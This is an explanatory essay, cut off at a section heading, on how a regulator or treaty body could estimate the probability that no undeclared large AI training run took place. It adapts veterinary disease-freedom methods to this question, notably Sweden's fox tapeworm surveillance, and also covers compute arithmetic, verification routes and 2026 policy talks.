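# Statistically certifying that no undeclared frontier AI training run has taken place

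## What would it mean to certify that no undeclared training run took place?

A certificate of absence would give the probability that no undeclared AI training run above an agreed size took place in a given territory and period. A run is undeclared if nobody reported it to the national regulator or treaty party entitled to know of it. No government, treaty organization or private auditor issues such a certificate today. The idea comes from veterinary medicine, where authorities use years of negative tests to calculate the probability that a country is free of a disease.

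### Training runs and the traces they leave

To train an AI model, a developer starts with a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, feeds it text or other data, and corrects the parameters after each batch so that the network predicts the data better. A training run is one such process from start to finish. Engineers measure its size by counting the arithmetic it takes, in floating-point operations (FLOP), and write the totals as powers of ten because they are so large. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data.

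Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, its 2024 model, for anyone to check the rule. Meta trained this 405-billion-parameter model on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same figure Meta reports.

Developers do this work on AI chips, processors that carry out huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. The usual unit of comparison is Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the number format usual for training. Analysts count mixed collections of chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the H100's capacity counts as two. No chip sustains its top speed throughout a real run, because it spends time waiting for memory and for other chips. Meta reported about 31 million chip-hours for the 405B model, which implies that its chips averaged roughly 35 percent of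 their theoretical maximum speed. The run would take about 80 days on 16,000 H100s, the most that Meta used at once.

Assuming for simplicity that an H100 reaches 40 percent of its top speed, it performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. A training run of 10^26 operations would then need 2.9 million chip-days, which could mean 29,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days or 10,000 for nine and a half months. Assuming also that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the larger cluster would draw about 40 megawatts continuously.

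A frontier training run is hard to carry out without leaving traces. Someone has to buy the chips, which few companies produce, and then house, power, cool and connect them. The people who operate the machines also know about the run. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, calls computing resources moderately transparent because data centers and their power sources are visible structures, and because an agreement could compel their owners to hand over logs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits its analysis to the use of thousands of AI chips for several months at a time. Activity far below that scale is hard to distinguish from ordinary commerce.

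### The four parts of the claim

The claim is that, with probability p, nobody carried out an undeclared training run larger than S in territory R during period T. The claim is usable only if it specifies all four terms.

The claim needs a minimum run size, S, because students and small firms train models every day without reporting them, so a claim about runs of every size would be false. A minimum size also limits the claim to runs that a search could plausibly find, and the search gets harder as S gets smaller. But a certificate that no undeclared run exceeded 10^26 operations could be true even if someone had trained a dangerous model with 10^25. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use a compute threshold as their example but call it a proxy, and they expect that agreements may one day have to cover what developers do with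 a model after its main training.

Territory matters because computing power can be rented across borders. In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers can rent capacity, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A certificate for Chinese soil could be accurate and still miss a Chinese run on rented machines in a third country. The parties therefore have to choose between certifying a territory and certifying an actor. If they certify an actor, they need the help of every state that hosts a relevant share of the chips. Daley concedes this limitation of his two-country example, which he offers as a simplification.

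A training run can span two certification periods. Suppose a developer starts a run in November and finishes in February, with fewer than S operations on either side of New Year. If each yearly certificate counts only the operations in its own twelve months, both could be correct even though a run above S took place. A workable definition would assign a run to the period in which its cumulative total passes S. Even then, a certificate for 2027 would not cover a model trained in 2026, which remains usable as long as anyone keeps a copy.

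The remaining term is p, the probability attached to the certificate. If it isn't stated, readers will assume their own, and a hawkish legislator and a treaty's chief negotiator will assume very different ones. Something like this happened in early 1963, in the talks on a comprehensive nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides bargained over on-site inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington asked for seven. In Daley's reading, both numbers were political judgments about how much remaining uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The talks failed, and that year's treaty did not cover underground tests. An explicit p would not have settled how much doubt was tolerable, but it would have let the two governments argue about that directly, instead of arguing over the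 number of inspections when nobody had stated how much assurance those inspections would provide.

### What an empty search is worth

Failing to find an undeclared training run is evidence that none took place only to the extent that the search would have found one. If the search method can't detect such a run, searching longer with the same method adds no evidence.

Two quantities make this exact. One is the prior, the probability that an undeclared run took place, judged before anyone looks at the results of the search. The other is sensitivity, the probability that the search would detect such a run if there was one. Call them π and s. If investigators clear up every false alarm, so that a territory with no hidden run always ends with a clean result, then

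P(no run, given nothing found) = (1 − π) / (1 − π × s).

Suppose π is 10 percent. A search with zero sensitivity leaves the probability of absence at 90 percent. A sensitivity of 50 percent raises it to 94.7 percent, and a sensitivity of 90 percent raises it to 98.9 percent. These inputs are illustrative, but the structure of the formula carries over to real cases, and it has no term for effort. Ten thousand satellite images or a hundred inspections raise the probability only if they raise s, and s can stay low despite a great deal of honest work if that work is done in the wrong place.

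The formula also shows that p and s are different numbers. An official who reports "90 percent confidence" because the search catches nine hidden runs in ten is reporting the sensitivity and leaving out how likely a hidden run was before the search.

### Where a run could be

A sensitivity applies only to a particular way of carrying out the run, so a verifier needs a list of those ways. Baker and colleagues provide an outline for that list. They distinguish checking that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules from checking that there are no undeclared uses, and they split the second check into two tasks. Verifiers must establish that the use of known AI data centers is fully accounted for, and that no actor has hidden data centers, or large scattered collections of chips, that could be used for a violation.

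This yields three routes by which an undeclared run could take place:

- a hidden site, meaning a data center that the verifier does not know of;
- hidden use of a declared site, where the building is on the list and the run is not;
- many small sites, none of which looks capable of a large run by itself.

Accounting for the work done in known data centers addresses hidden use of them. In Scher and Thiergart's description, the operator keeps a register of what the chips have been doing, the verifier tests whether the register is true, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. If an operator can pass off a training run as ordinary service to customers, the unexplained hours will be too few to raise suspicion. The search for undeclared runs therefore depends on checking declared work, even though Baker and colleagues list the two as separate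 goals.

An undeclared building has no register to test, and finding it depends on outside evidence such as chip sales, power supply, images and informants. Scher and Thiergart doubt that looking for secret data centers is the best way to start, and would rather track chips from the factory onward. They argue that covert sites may be hard to detect, whereas few companies make the chips, and the chips are closer to the activity that an agreement would regulate.

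Their other reason concerns small sites. Developers are getting better at distributed training, in which separate data centers work on one model, and Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a site that could contribute to a large run. By the arithmetic above, six such sites would supply the 29,000 H100-equivalents needed for a 10^26 run in 100 days, before any loss of efficiency from the distance between them. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to keep using a few big data centers where large runs are legal. Under a ban, however, violators would have a reason to spread the work out, and verifiers might then have to watch quite modest facilities.

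Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent layers of verification, from security features inside the chips to whistleblower programs. They conclude that states could eventually become confident in these layers, though many of the technologies do not yet exist or have not faced a serious attempt to defeat them. Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion but add that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras right away if governments let them in, so in the near term sensitivity depends more on what the inspected party permits than on engineering.

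### Who would want a certificate

Most of this literature is about verification between two rival states. Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their report as an answer to how the United States and China would check each other's compliance with a bilateral agreement, and they assume the likely violator is a sophisticated state with ample resources. Daley describes a specific agreement in which each country must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips, and allow it to be monitored. A joint secretariat receives narrowly defined records, compares them with chip inventories, and asks for access when it finds a discrepancy.

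Daley's bargain is modest because it only requires the parties to warn each other and leaves them free to continue. Even so, it appeals only to governments that fear surprise more than they value a secret lead. If the leading country believes that a large enough lead would become permanent, it will have no reason to give warnings, though the laggard would welcome them. Daley also takes from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman the point that access which reassures a rival can expose weaknesses for the rival to exploit. A government that demands a higher p from the other side should expect to open more of its own data centers in return.

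A domestic regulator would be in a stronger position. It can demand records under penalty of law and send in inspectors without negotiating, and it usually suspects a company whose employees live under its jurisdiction. But its authority ends at the border, and it may have none over a secret program run by its own government. The same four-part sentence would therefore have a narrower meaning from a regulator than from a treaty body.

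### Laws and talks as of December 2026

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the closest any law comes to requiring developers to declare large training runs. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Reaching 10^25 operations takes about 2,900 H100s running for 100 days at the assumed 40 percent of top speed. The duty applies to companies that put models on the EU market, and the Act exempts AI systems that serve only military, defense or national security purposes. It therefore largely excludes secret state programs, which worry treaty designers most.

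In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses the same threshold to define the models it covers. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state, but it does not require them to report a training run as such. The European and Californian laws both rely on developers' own disclosures, and neither sets up a search for undisclosed runs.

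Governments have agreed to less. Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026 produced two agreements on AI, described in nearly the same words in the White House's account and in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The countries set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents. The journalist Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House had not defined an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) added in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would notify the other about. Analysts in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* nonetheless valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes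 from escalating. They may be right, but an incident channel depends on governments choosing to share information, so it cannot be relied on to reveal a training run that a government is hiding.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, which Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention. None of these commitments sets a size above which a country must declare a training run, and none provides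 for counting chips or inspecting a data center. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already ruled out letting the dialogue "drift toward global governance", in a post that Stan quotes. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and AsiaOne lists tariffs as the unfinished business for that meeting.

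## How do veterinary authorities show that a country is free of a disease?

A verifier who finds nothing must know how sensitive the search was to calculate the probability that nothing was there, and negative results alone can't reveal that sensitivity. Veterinary epidemiologists meet this problem whenever a country wants recognition as free of a disease. Countries free of a disease may restrict imports that could carry it, and their trading partners want evidence before they accept the restriction. No test is perfect and no country can test every fox or cow, so authorities calculate how likely their surveillance would have been to find the disease if it had been present. They then use that figure to work out how strongly the lack of findings supports the claim that the country is free of the disease.

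For a long time, veterinary authorities could quantify only the evidence from well-designed random surveys, and experts weighed less structured evidence by judgment. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) showed how to estimate the sensitivity of each source, combine the sources, and use evidence from earlier years. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) still describes this as the reference method.

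### Assuming that the disease is present

Veterinary authorities test the null hypothesis that the disease is present at or above a chosen level, called the design prevalence (P*), against the alternative that its prevalence is below P*. If surveillance with a 95 percent chance of detecting the disease at P* finds nothing, they reject the null hypothesis. Such surveillance would miss a disease present at P* one time in twenty.

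Veterinary authorities can show only that prevalence is below P*, so a few animals may still be infected. They cannot set P* at zero, because finding a single infected animal would mean testing nearly the whole population. They infer that the disease is absent because an established infection usually spreads, and they choose a P* that they would expect any such infection to exceed. Training runs do not spread, so a regime that searched for hidden runs would need another reason for its choice of minimum size.

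### A scenario tree for Swiss cattle

A scenario tree starts from the assumption that the country is infected and maps the steps that lead one animal or one farm to a positive or negative test. *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling to substantiate freedom from disease* (Blickenstorfer, Schwermer and colleagues, 2011) builds such trees for two cattle diseases that Switzerland has been free of since 1994. One is infectious bovine rhinotracheitis (IBR), a viral infection of the airways.

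The tree has three types of node. Category nodes divide the farms by anything that affects their chance of infection, such as whether they have imported cattle. An infection node then separates infected farms from uninfected ones, and a detection node separates the infected farms that the test would detect from those it would miss.

A tree with a single category node, for farms near the national border, is enough to show the arithmetic. These farms make up 10 percent of the Swiss total, and the experts' central estimate was that they run four times the usual risk of IBR. The design prevalence was 0.2 percent of herds. The two groups must average out to that figure, so the probability of infection is 0.62 percent near the border and 0.15 percent elsewhere. The blood test catches 99.3 percent of infected herds. Multiplying along each path that ends in detection, and adding the results, gives

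(0.10 × 0.00615 × 0.993) + (0.90 × 0.00154 × 0.993) ≈ 0.002.

This is the chance that one randomly chosen farm tests positive if the disease is present at the design prevalence. The category node leaves the average unchanged, but it shows which farms are most useful to test. Testing one border farm is as informative as testing four others, so testing about 380 border farms gives the same 90 percent chance of detection as testing 1,158 randomly chosen farms.

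The full IBR tree had five risk factors and therefore 32 combinations. About 40 percent of the country's 52,176 cattle farms had none of the factors, and exactly one farm had all five. Blickenstorfer and colleagues combined a random sample of 1,158 farms with 83 farms from the riskiest groups. Each part had a 90 percent chance of detecting the disease, so the chance that both would miss it was 1 percent. A purely random sample would need 2,259 farms to reach the same 99 percent chance of detection, compared with 1,241 for the combined design. The combined design cut the cost of the survey by 40 percent.

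The saving depends on the accuracy of the risk estimates, which came from a questionnaire sent to 15 experts. Switzerland had no current cases to check them against. For the other disease, enzootic bovine leucosis, the experts judged most risk factors to be weaker, and the same approach saved only 8 percent.

### From one animal to a year of surveillance

If a test detects an infected animal with probability Se, then a randomly chosen animal is both infected and detected with probability Se × P*. The chance that at least one of n animals tests positive is

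sample sensitivity = 1 − (1 − Se × P*)^n.

If a country samples 300 foxes with a test that catches 98 percent of infected ones, it has about a 95 percent chance of detecting the disease at a design prevalence of 1 percent. At 0.1 percent, the chance falls to about 25 percent, and the country would need to test roughly 3,050 foxes to get back to 95 percent. A country can therefore report a high or a low survey sensitivity for the same work, depending on the prevalence it sets out to detect.

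When several components look for the same disease, the system misses it only if all of them do. If they fail independently of one another, the chances of a miss multiply:

system sensitivity = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × (1 − s₃) …

The best-documented relevant use of these formulas concerns the fox tapeworm, *Echinococcus multilocularis*. The adult worm lives in foxes and other canids, and its larvae live in voles. People who swallow the eggs can develop a tumor-like growth in the liver, which kills more than 90 percent of untreated patients within ten years. Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway had never found the parasite and required owners to deworm dogs and cats before bringing them in. To keep that rule, the countries had to show they were free of the parasite.

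*Combining information from surveys of several species* (Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues, 2011) uses ten years of results from five animal groups: foxes, raccoon dogs, pigs kept outdoors, wild boar, and voles and lemmings. It sets a design prevalence for each group. For foxes and raccoon dogs this is 1 percent, following a European recommendation. For pigs and voles it is a tenth of the lowest prevalence reported from infected areas, and for wild boar it is twice the figure for pigs.

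The table shows the calculation for Sweden's surveillance in 2009, when no voles were sampled. It uses only the study's central estimates, whereas Wahlström and colleagues drew each uncertain input from a range and ran the model 5,000 times.

| Component | Animals examined | Chance of detecting an infected animal | Design prevalence | Component sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red foxes | 305 | 84% | 1% | 92% |
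| Raccoon dogs | 28 | 98% | 1% | 24% |
| Wild boar | 47,310 | 0.35% | 0.02% | 3% |
| Outdoor pigs | 6,142 | 0.7% | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| All four together | | | | 94% |

The 47,310 wild boar added very little, far less than the 28 raccoon dogs, because the hunters and meat inspectors who examined the boar had never seen the parasite's lesions and would almost certainly have overlooked them. Skill also mattered with voles. Laypeople in Sweden dissected 1,000 voles a year from 2005 to 2007, which gave that component a sensitivity of about 20 percent. If biologists as experienced as Finland's had done the dissections, the sensitivity would have been 88 percent.

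### From one year to ten

The earlier formula for an empty search then gives the probability that the country is free of the disease as (1 − π) / (1 − π × s), where s is the year's sensitivity and π is the probability of infection before the year's results.

The disease may arrive the following year, so the probability of infection has to rise again before the next results come in. If q is the probability of infection that remains after this year's results, and i is the introduction risk, then

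next year's π = q + i − q × i.

The subtraction avoids counting twice the case in which the disease was already present and arrived again.

Wahlström and colleagues' central estimate was a 45 percent chance that Sweden would import at least one infected dog in a year. They gave such a dog a 60 percent chance of shedding enough eggs, and the eggs a 50 percent chance of landing where they could start a local cycle. Multiplying these probabilities gives an introduction risk of 13.5 percent a year.

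The calculation began in January 2000 with a 50 percent prior probability that Sweden was free of the parasite, as though nothing was known either way. Sweden examined only 11 foxes that year, which raised the probability to 53 percent. The risk that the parasite had since entered the country lowered it to 46 percent at the start of 2001. That year's 342 foxes raised it to about 94 percent, and the 2002 results raised it to about 98 percent. From then on it fell to roughly 85 percent every New Year and recovered as new results came in. The published figure for December 2009 was 99 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 97 to 99.5 percent.

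By then the starting assumption no longer mattered. When Wahlström and colleagues lowered the initial probability of infection from 0.5 to 0.2, the probability of freedom for 2000 jumped from 0.53 to 0.82, but the one for 2009 stayed the same. Old results lose their value in the same way. If s and i stay constant, and s is larger than i, the two formulas together make the year-end probability settle at

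(s − i) / (s × (1 − i)).

With Sweden's 94 percent sensitivity and 13.5 percent introduction risk, the probability that the country is free of the disease levels off at 99 percent. With 50 percent sensitivity and the same introduction risk, it levels off at 84 percent, and further decades of clean results would not raise it.

The introduction risk therefore has a lasting effect on the answer, and it is among the hardest inputs to justify. Meletis and colleagues consider it almost impossible to estimate from data, because a country that keeps a disease out has few or no past introductions to count. They suggest treating it as a belief that may have a rational basis.

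### Conditions for the calculation to hold

The method allows for missed infections but assumes there are no false positives (perfect specificity), because laboratories follow up every positive result until they confirm it or rule it out. This assumption is reasonable where the follow-up is actually done. In some years, Sweden's screening test for tapeworm proteins gave false positives for as many as a fifth of uninfected samples, according to a personal communication cited in *A semi-automated magnetic capture probe based DNA extraction and real-time PCR method* (Isaksson, Hagström and colleagues, 2014). The laboratory resolved those cases by examining the foxes' intestines for worms, and a single confirmed case would have ended the claim of freedom.

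The calculation also needs a known test sensitivity, which a country without the disease cannot measure on its own animals. Laboratories instead add parasite eggs or worms to clean samples and check how often the test finds them. In Norway's trials, the test found the parasite in 56 percent of samples with one egg, 89 percent of those with ten eggs and 93 percent of those with a whole worm (Rusinà and Zancanaro, 2026, *Annual assessment of Echinococcus multilocularis surveillance reports submitted in 2026*). A single figure for Se therefore depends on a guess about how heavily infected the animals are. Norway had already had to revise such a figure once, after its veterinary institute compared methods with Sweden's and the two found that an earlier Norwegian test was less sensitive than its users had believed (Wahlström, Enemark and colleagues, 2015, *Present status, actions taken and future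 considerations*).

The sample formula treats each animal as an independent draw with the same chance of infection. Suppose that all the infected foxes live in 1 percent of a country and make up a tenth of the foxes there, so that national prevalence is 0.1 percent. A random sample of 3,000 foxes would include about 30 from the infected area and would still have a 95 percent chance of detecting the disease. If hunters happened to send in no foxes from that area, the chance would be zero, but the formula would still give 95 percent. Someone who knew where the infected area was could get about a 95 percent chance by testing only 30 foxes from it. Clustering therefore makes the disease harder to detect mainly when the sampling is also uneven, as it nearly always is for wild animals.

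### The fox tapeworm in Sweden

Wahlström and colleagues published their estimate of 0.99 on February 11, 2011. That month, Swedish scientists found the parasite in a fox that a hunter had shot in December 2010 near Lanneröd, in the southwest.

Wahlström, Lindberg and colleagues (2012) report in *Investigations and actions taken during 2011* that the authorities then asked hunters for about 3,000 foxes, enough to give a 95 percent chance of detecting the parasite if 0.1 percent of foxes carried it. By the end of March, after 1,140 foxes, they had found one more infected fox, shot by the same hunter in the same place as the earlier one. In April they found an infected fox near Katrineholm, more than 200 kilometers away, and in May another outside Borlänge, still farther north. Officials had been studying whether they could eradicate the parasite, but now gave up the idea. The completed survey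 found 3 infected foxes among 2,985, or 0.1 percent. Isaksson and colleagues report that a second national screening found the parasite in 2 of 2,158 fecal samples, about the same rate.

The published figure was consistent with the survey. It referred to infection at the design prevalence, which was 1 percent for foxes, and the survey found 0.1 percent. Sweden had also met the European Union's definition of freedom, which required 95 percent confidence that prevalence was below 1 percent. But an official who read "0.99 probability of freedom" would reasonably have taken it to mean that Sweden had no infected foxes, and the calculation could not support that.

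The 2011 study contained the warning, because Wahlström and colleagues had rerun the model with lower design prevalences for foxes. Sweden's probability of freedom fell to 0.95 at a design prevalence of 0.5 percent and to 0.54 at 0.05 percent. Norway's fell to 0.35 at the lower level, below the 0.5 it had started from. Even with ten years of clean results, the risk of introduction had raised the estimated probability of infection faster than such weak surveillance could reduce it. Finland's probability of freedom stayed at 0.98 because the rerun changed only the figure for foxes, and Finland also had strong evidence from voles and raccoon dogs.

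They had also noticed that an introduction risk of 13.5 percent a year implies about a 77 percent chance of at least one successful introduction over ten years, which fits poorly with a finding that the parasite was almost certainly absent. They suggested that either they had overestimated the introduction risk or the parasite had already established itself below the design prevalence.

Nobody knows whether the parasite was in Sweden in December 2009. It could have arrived later, because the first infected fox died a year after the date to which the 0.99 applied. Sweden had replaced quarantine with veterinary certificates for dogs from certain European countries in 1994, and stopped routinely checking those certificates when it joined the EU in 1995. Dog imports had grown substantially since then. Wahlström and colleagues considered illegally imported dogs the most probable source if the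 introduction was recent, but they also thought the parasite could have been present undetected for a long time.

The infected foxes came from three widely separated places, and reports from Japan suggest that the parasite can spread slowly. Both facts support a longer presence. A single introduction in 2010 would hardly explain infections so far apart, although several infected dogs might. The ten years of negative results are evidence against a long presence, but weaker evidence than they seem. If 0.1 percent of foxes had been infected throughout 2000–2009, a random sample of 2,962 foxes, the number Sweden sampled, would have had about an 8 percent chance of missing the parasite at the test sensitivities the study assumed.

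Even that figure may be too low, because the screening test used in those years caught only 40 percent of foxes with 20 worms or fewer. Five of the seven infected Swedish foxes with published worm counts had 11 or fewer. If earlier infections were equally light, the chance of missing the parasite for the whole decade rises to about 17 percent. This second estimate relies on only seven foxes, but neither estimate is low enough to rule out that the parasite had been present for a long time. In 2015 Wahlström and colleagues still considered the question open and were waiting for genetic comparisons of the parasites.

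Later fieldwork showed how unevenly the parasite was distributed. Miller, Olsson and colleagues (2016), in *Support for targeted sampling of red fox (Vulpes vulpes) feces in Sweden*, looked for fox droppings in the kind of fields where they expected infected voles. They found the parasite in 41 of 714 samples, including 13 of 25 at a single site, though one fox can leave several droppings. All the positive samples came from a few sites in four regions, two of which had not been known to have or lack the parasite. They took about a quarter as many samples as the first national survey but found more than ten times as many positives. A targeted search near Uppsala in 2025 found the parasite in 9 of 90 foxes.

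Sweden lost its import rule because of the discovery, and from 2012 owners no longer had to deworm pets before entry. The discovery also raised concern in neighboring Norway, which had designed its surveillance around the same 1 percent figure. A Norwegian scientific committee warned in 2012 that nearly 1,000 foxes could become infected there before anyone detected the first case.

### Newer methods and current official use

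Meletis and colleagues review several later extensions of scenario trees. Large trees become unwieldy because many of their branches repeat one another. A Bayesian belief network represents the same probabilities in a web of linked variables, which makes calculations for complicated systems easier. Few authorities use these networks, though, because the software is specialized and awkward. Modelers also simulate an infection spreading through herds and count how often a given surveillance program would detect it. Researchers in Ireland and Sweden have done this for paratuberculosis, a chronic intestinal disease of cattle.

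Other methods use data from real cases. Bayesian prevalence models jointly estimate infection at the animal, herd and regional levels, and researchers have applied one to chronic wasting disease in deer. The STOC free model, which its developers have tried in four European countries, uses each herd's history of test results to estimate the probability that the herd is infected in the latest month. Both approaches can correct a mistaken assumption about a test or a risk factor if the data include populations where the disease is still circulating. Meletis and colleagues point out that where the disease is absent, the models only reproduce the assumptions put into them. A regime that had never caught an undeclared training run would likewise have no cases with which to correct its assumptions.

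Official practice is simpler than any of this. To keep their deworming rules, Finland, Ireland, Northern Ireland and Norway must show every year that their surveillance would detect the fox tapeworm at a prevalence of no more than 1 percent, with at least 95 percent confidence. Rusinà and Zancanaro, who check the results for the European Food Safety Authority, found that all four met the requirement in 2025:

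- Finland tested 492 foxes and raccoon dogs, for a sensitivity of 97.9 percent.
- Ireland tested 393 foxes, for 95.4 percent.
- Northern Ireland tested 390 foxes, for 95.4 percent.
- Norway tested 505 foxes, for 95.9 percent, using a cautious estimate of how well its test works.

None of the four found the parasite. Rusinà and Zancanaro also treated the island of Ireland as one territory, because foxes cross the border freely. They multiplied the two chances of missing the parasite to calculate a combined sensitivity of 99.8 percent.

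These percentages, like the "95 percent confidence" in the EU rule, are sensitivities, and the rule includes no prior or introduction risk. Meletis and colleagues distinguish three types of standard: the oldest, which includes the EU rule, is based on sensitivity, another on the probability of freedom, and a newer one on the expected cost of being wrong. The samples are not random, since they depend on where hunters hunt. In Finland, 81 percent came from a zone in the southeast where the authorities already collect animals to monitor rabies vaccination. That may do little harm, because the zone is close to infected areas and is a sensible place to look.

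The design prevalence in the EU rule is still 1 percent, ten times the level found in Sweden in 2011. At that lower level, Ireland's tests of 393 foxes would have had about a 26 percent chance of detecting the parasite.

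## How small a training run must the surveillance be able to find?

A regime that searches for undeclared training runs has to choose a design run, the smallest run its search must be able to find. This is the counterpart of design prevalence in veterinary surveillance. The choice affects how much assurance a certificate provides. Sweden calculated a 99 percent probability that it was free of an infection, but that figure was for an infection ten times as common as the one that turned up. Since a training run doesn't spread as an infection does, the people choosing the design run have to start from the models they most want to know about, estimate how much computation those models take, and convert that into things a search could find.

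### From operations to chips and megawatts

An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The number of chips a run needs is then

chips = operations ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 86,400 × days).

For 10^26 operations in 90 days, this gives about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, they draw roughly 45 megawatts. A run of 10^25 operations needs a tenth as many chips and a tenth of the power. A developer who is willing to wait can make do with far less:

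| Length of run | Chips for 10^26 | Power for 10^26 | Chips for 10^25 | Power for 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 32,000 | 45 MW | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 270 days | 10,700 | 15 MW | 1,070 | 1.5 MW |
| 740 days | 3,900 | 5.5 MW | 390 | 0.55 MW |

The total energy is the same in every row, about 97 gigawatt-hours for the larger run. Spreading it over a longer run makes the site smaller and its power draw less conspicuous.

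The research group Epoch AI calculates that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense today, because a developer who started later with better chips and methods would overtake them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets the longest sensible run at one divided by the sum of the growth rates of hardware, software and spending, which is about four and a half months at current rates. If a treaty slowed annual growth to 6 percent for hardware, 50 percent for software and 3 percent for spending, the limit would rise to 740 days. A treaty that slowed AI would therefore make small, slow hidden runs more attractive. A long run also gives informants and inspectors more time to find it, but Rahman still expects some violators to choose one.

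A run also needs fewer chips and less power as chips improve. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year, and leading chips do about 40 percent more computation per watt each year. On chips two years ahead of the H100 by those trends, the 90-day run of 10^26 operations would need about 12,600 chips and 23 megawatts. Counting in H100-equivalents corrects for the smaller number of chips but not for the lower power, so a search for sites above a fixed number of megawatts will miss larger and larger runs unless the threshold keeps falling. The figures above assume 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a developer who could train entirely in 8-bit format, at the same share of top speed, would need about half the chips and half the power.

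The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), so the 32,000 chips in the example are about 0.2 percent of the total. By Epoch AI's count, Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, enough for another 32,000-chip cluster every day and a half.

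A run of 10^26 operations is also no longer exceptional. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first model to pass that size was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch's trend line projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

### Better methods need less computation

A design run of fixed size goes out of date because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is that the training computation needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 a year from now, so a 90-day run would need 3,200 chips instead of 32,000. The same drop would take more than three years at twofold a year and about seven months at fiftyfold.

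Other estimates don't narrow the range much. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at how quickly later models match a level that others have already reached, which is what matters for someone copying the frontier in secret. It finds a 16-fold to 60-fold improvement a year, depending on how it averages the trends, and forecasts 20-fold for the following year, with an interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. An older, widely used estimate is threefold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrives at about threefold, but from the price of running models rather than the cost of training them.

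Some of the disagreement arises because companies seldom publish how much computation they used, and some may reflect a real difference between large and small runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the biggest algorithmic improvements help mainly in large runs. For training runs of 10^16 operations, a decade of progress may have cut the computation needed by only a factor of 20, compared with an earlier general estimate of 22,000. If that pattern holds, a low threshold should become outdated more slowly than a high one. But the experiments supporting it stop at about 10^18 operations, a hundred-millionth of the design run discussed here.

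Much of the saving may come from better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired each year's methods with each year's public datasets from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on every combination. Newer data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12 and newer methods by 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the combined gain is about 1.9-fold a year. They warn that data quality may matter less for large models. Where it does matter, it makes verification harder, because a dataset is easy to copy and counting chips won't show who has it. A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities for 3 percent of its training computation.

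All these estimates rest on models released before 2026, and progress may have sped up since. In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that this loss had been falling about seven times faster since February than from 2022 through 2025. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by the LessWrong user gw, offers a less dramatic explanation, that two years of delayed research and scaling-up arrived at once. Loss falls both when runs get bigger and when methods get better, so nobody outside OpenAI can yet use this record to work out how quickly a threshold becomes outdated. A regime would have to review its design run at least once a year, and probably more often.

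### Many sites can do the work of one

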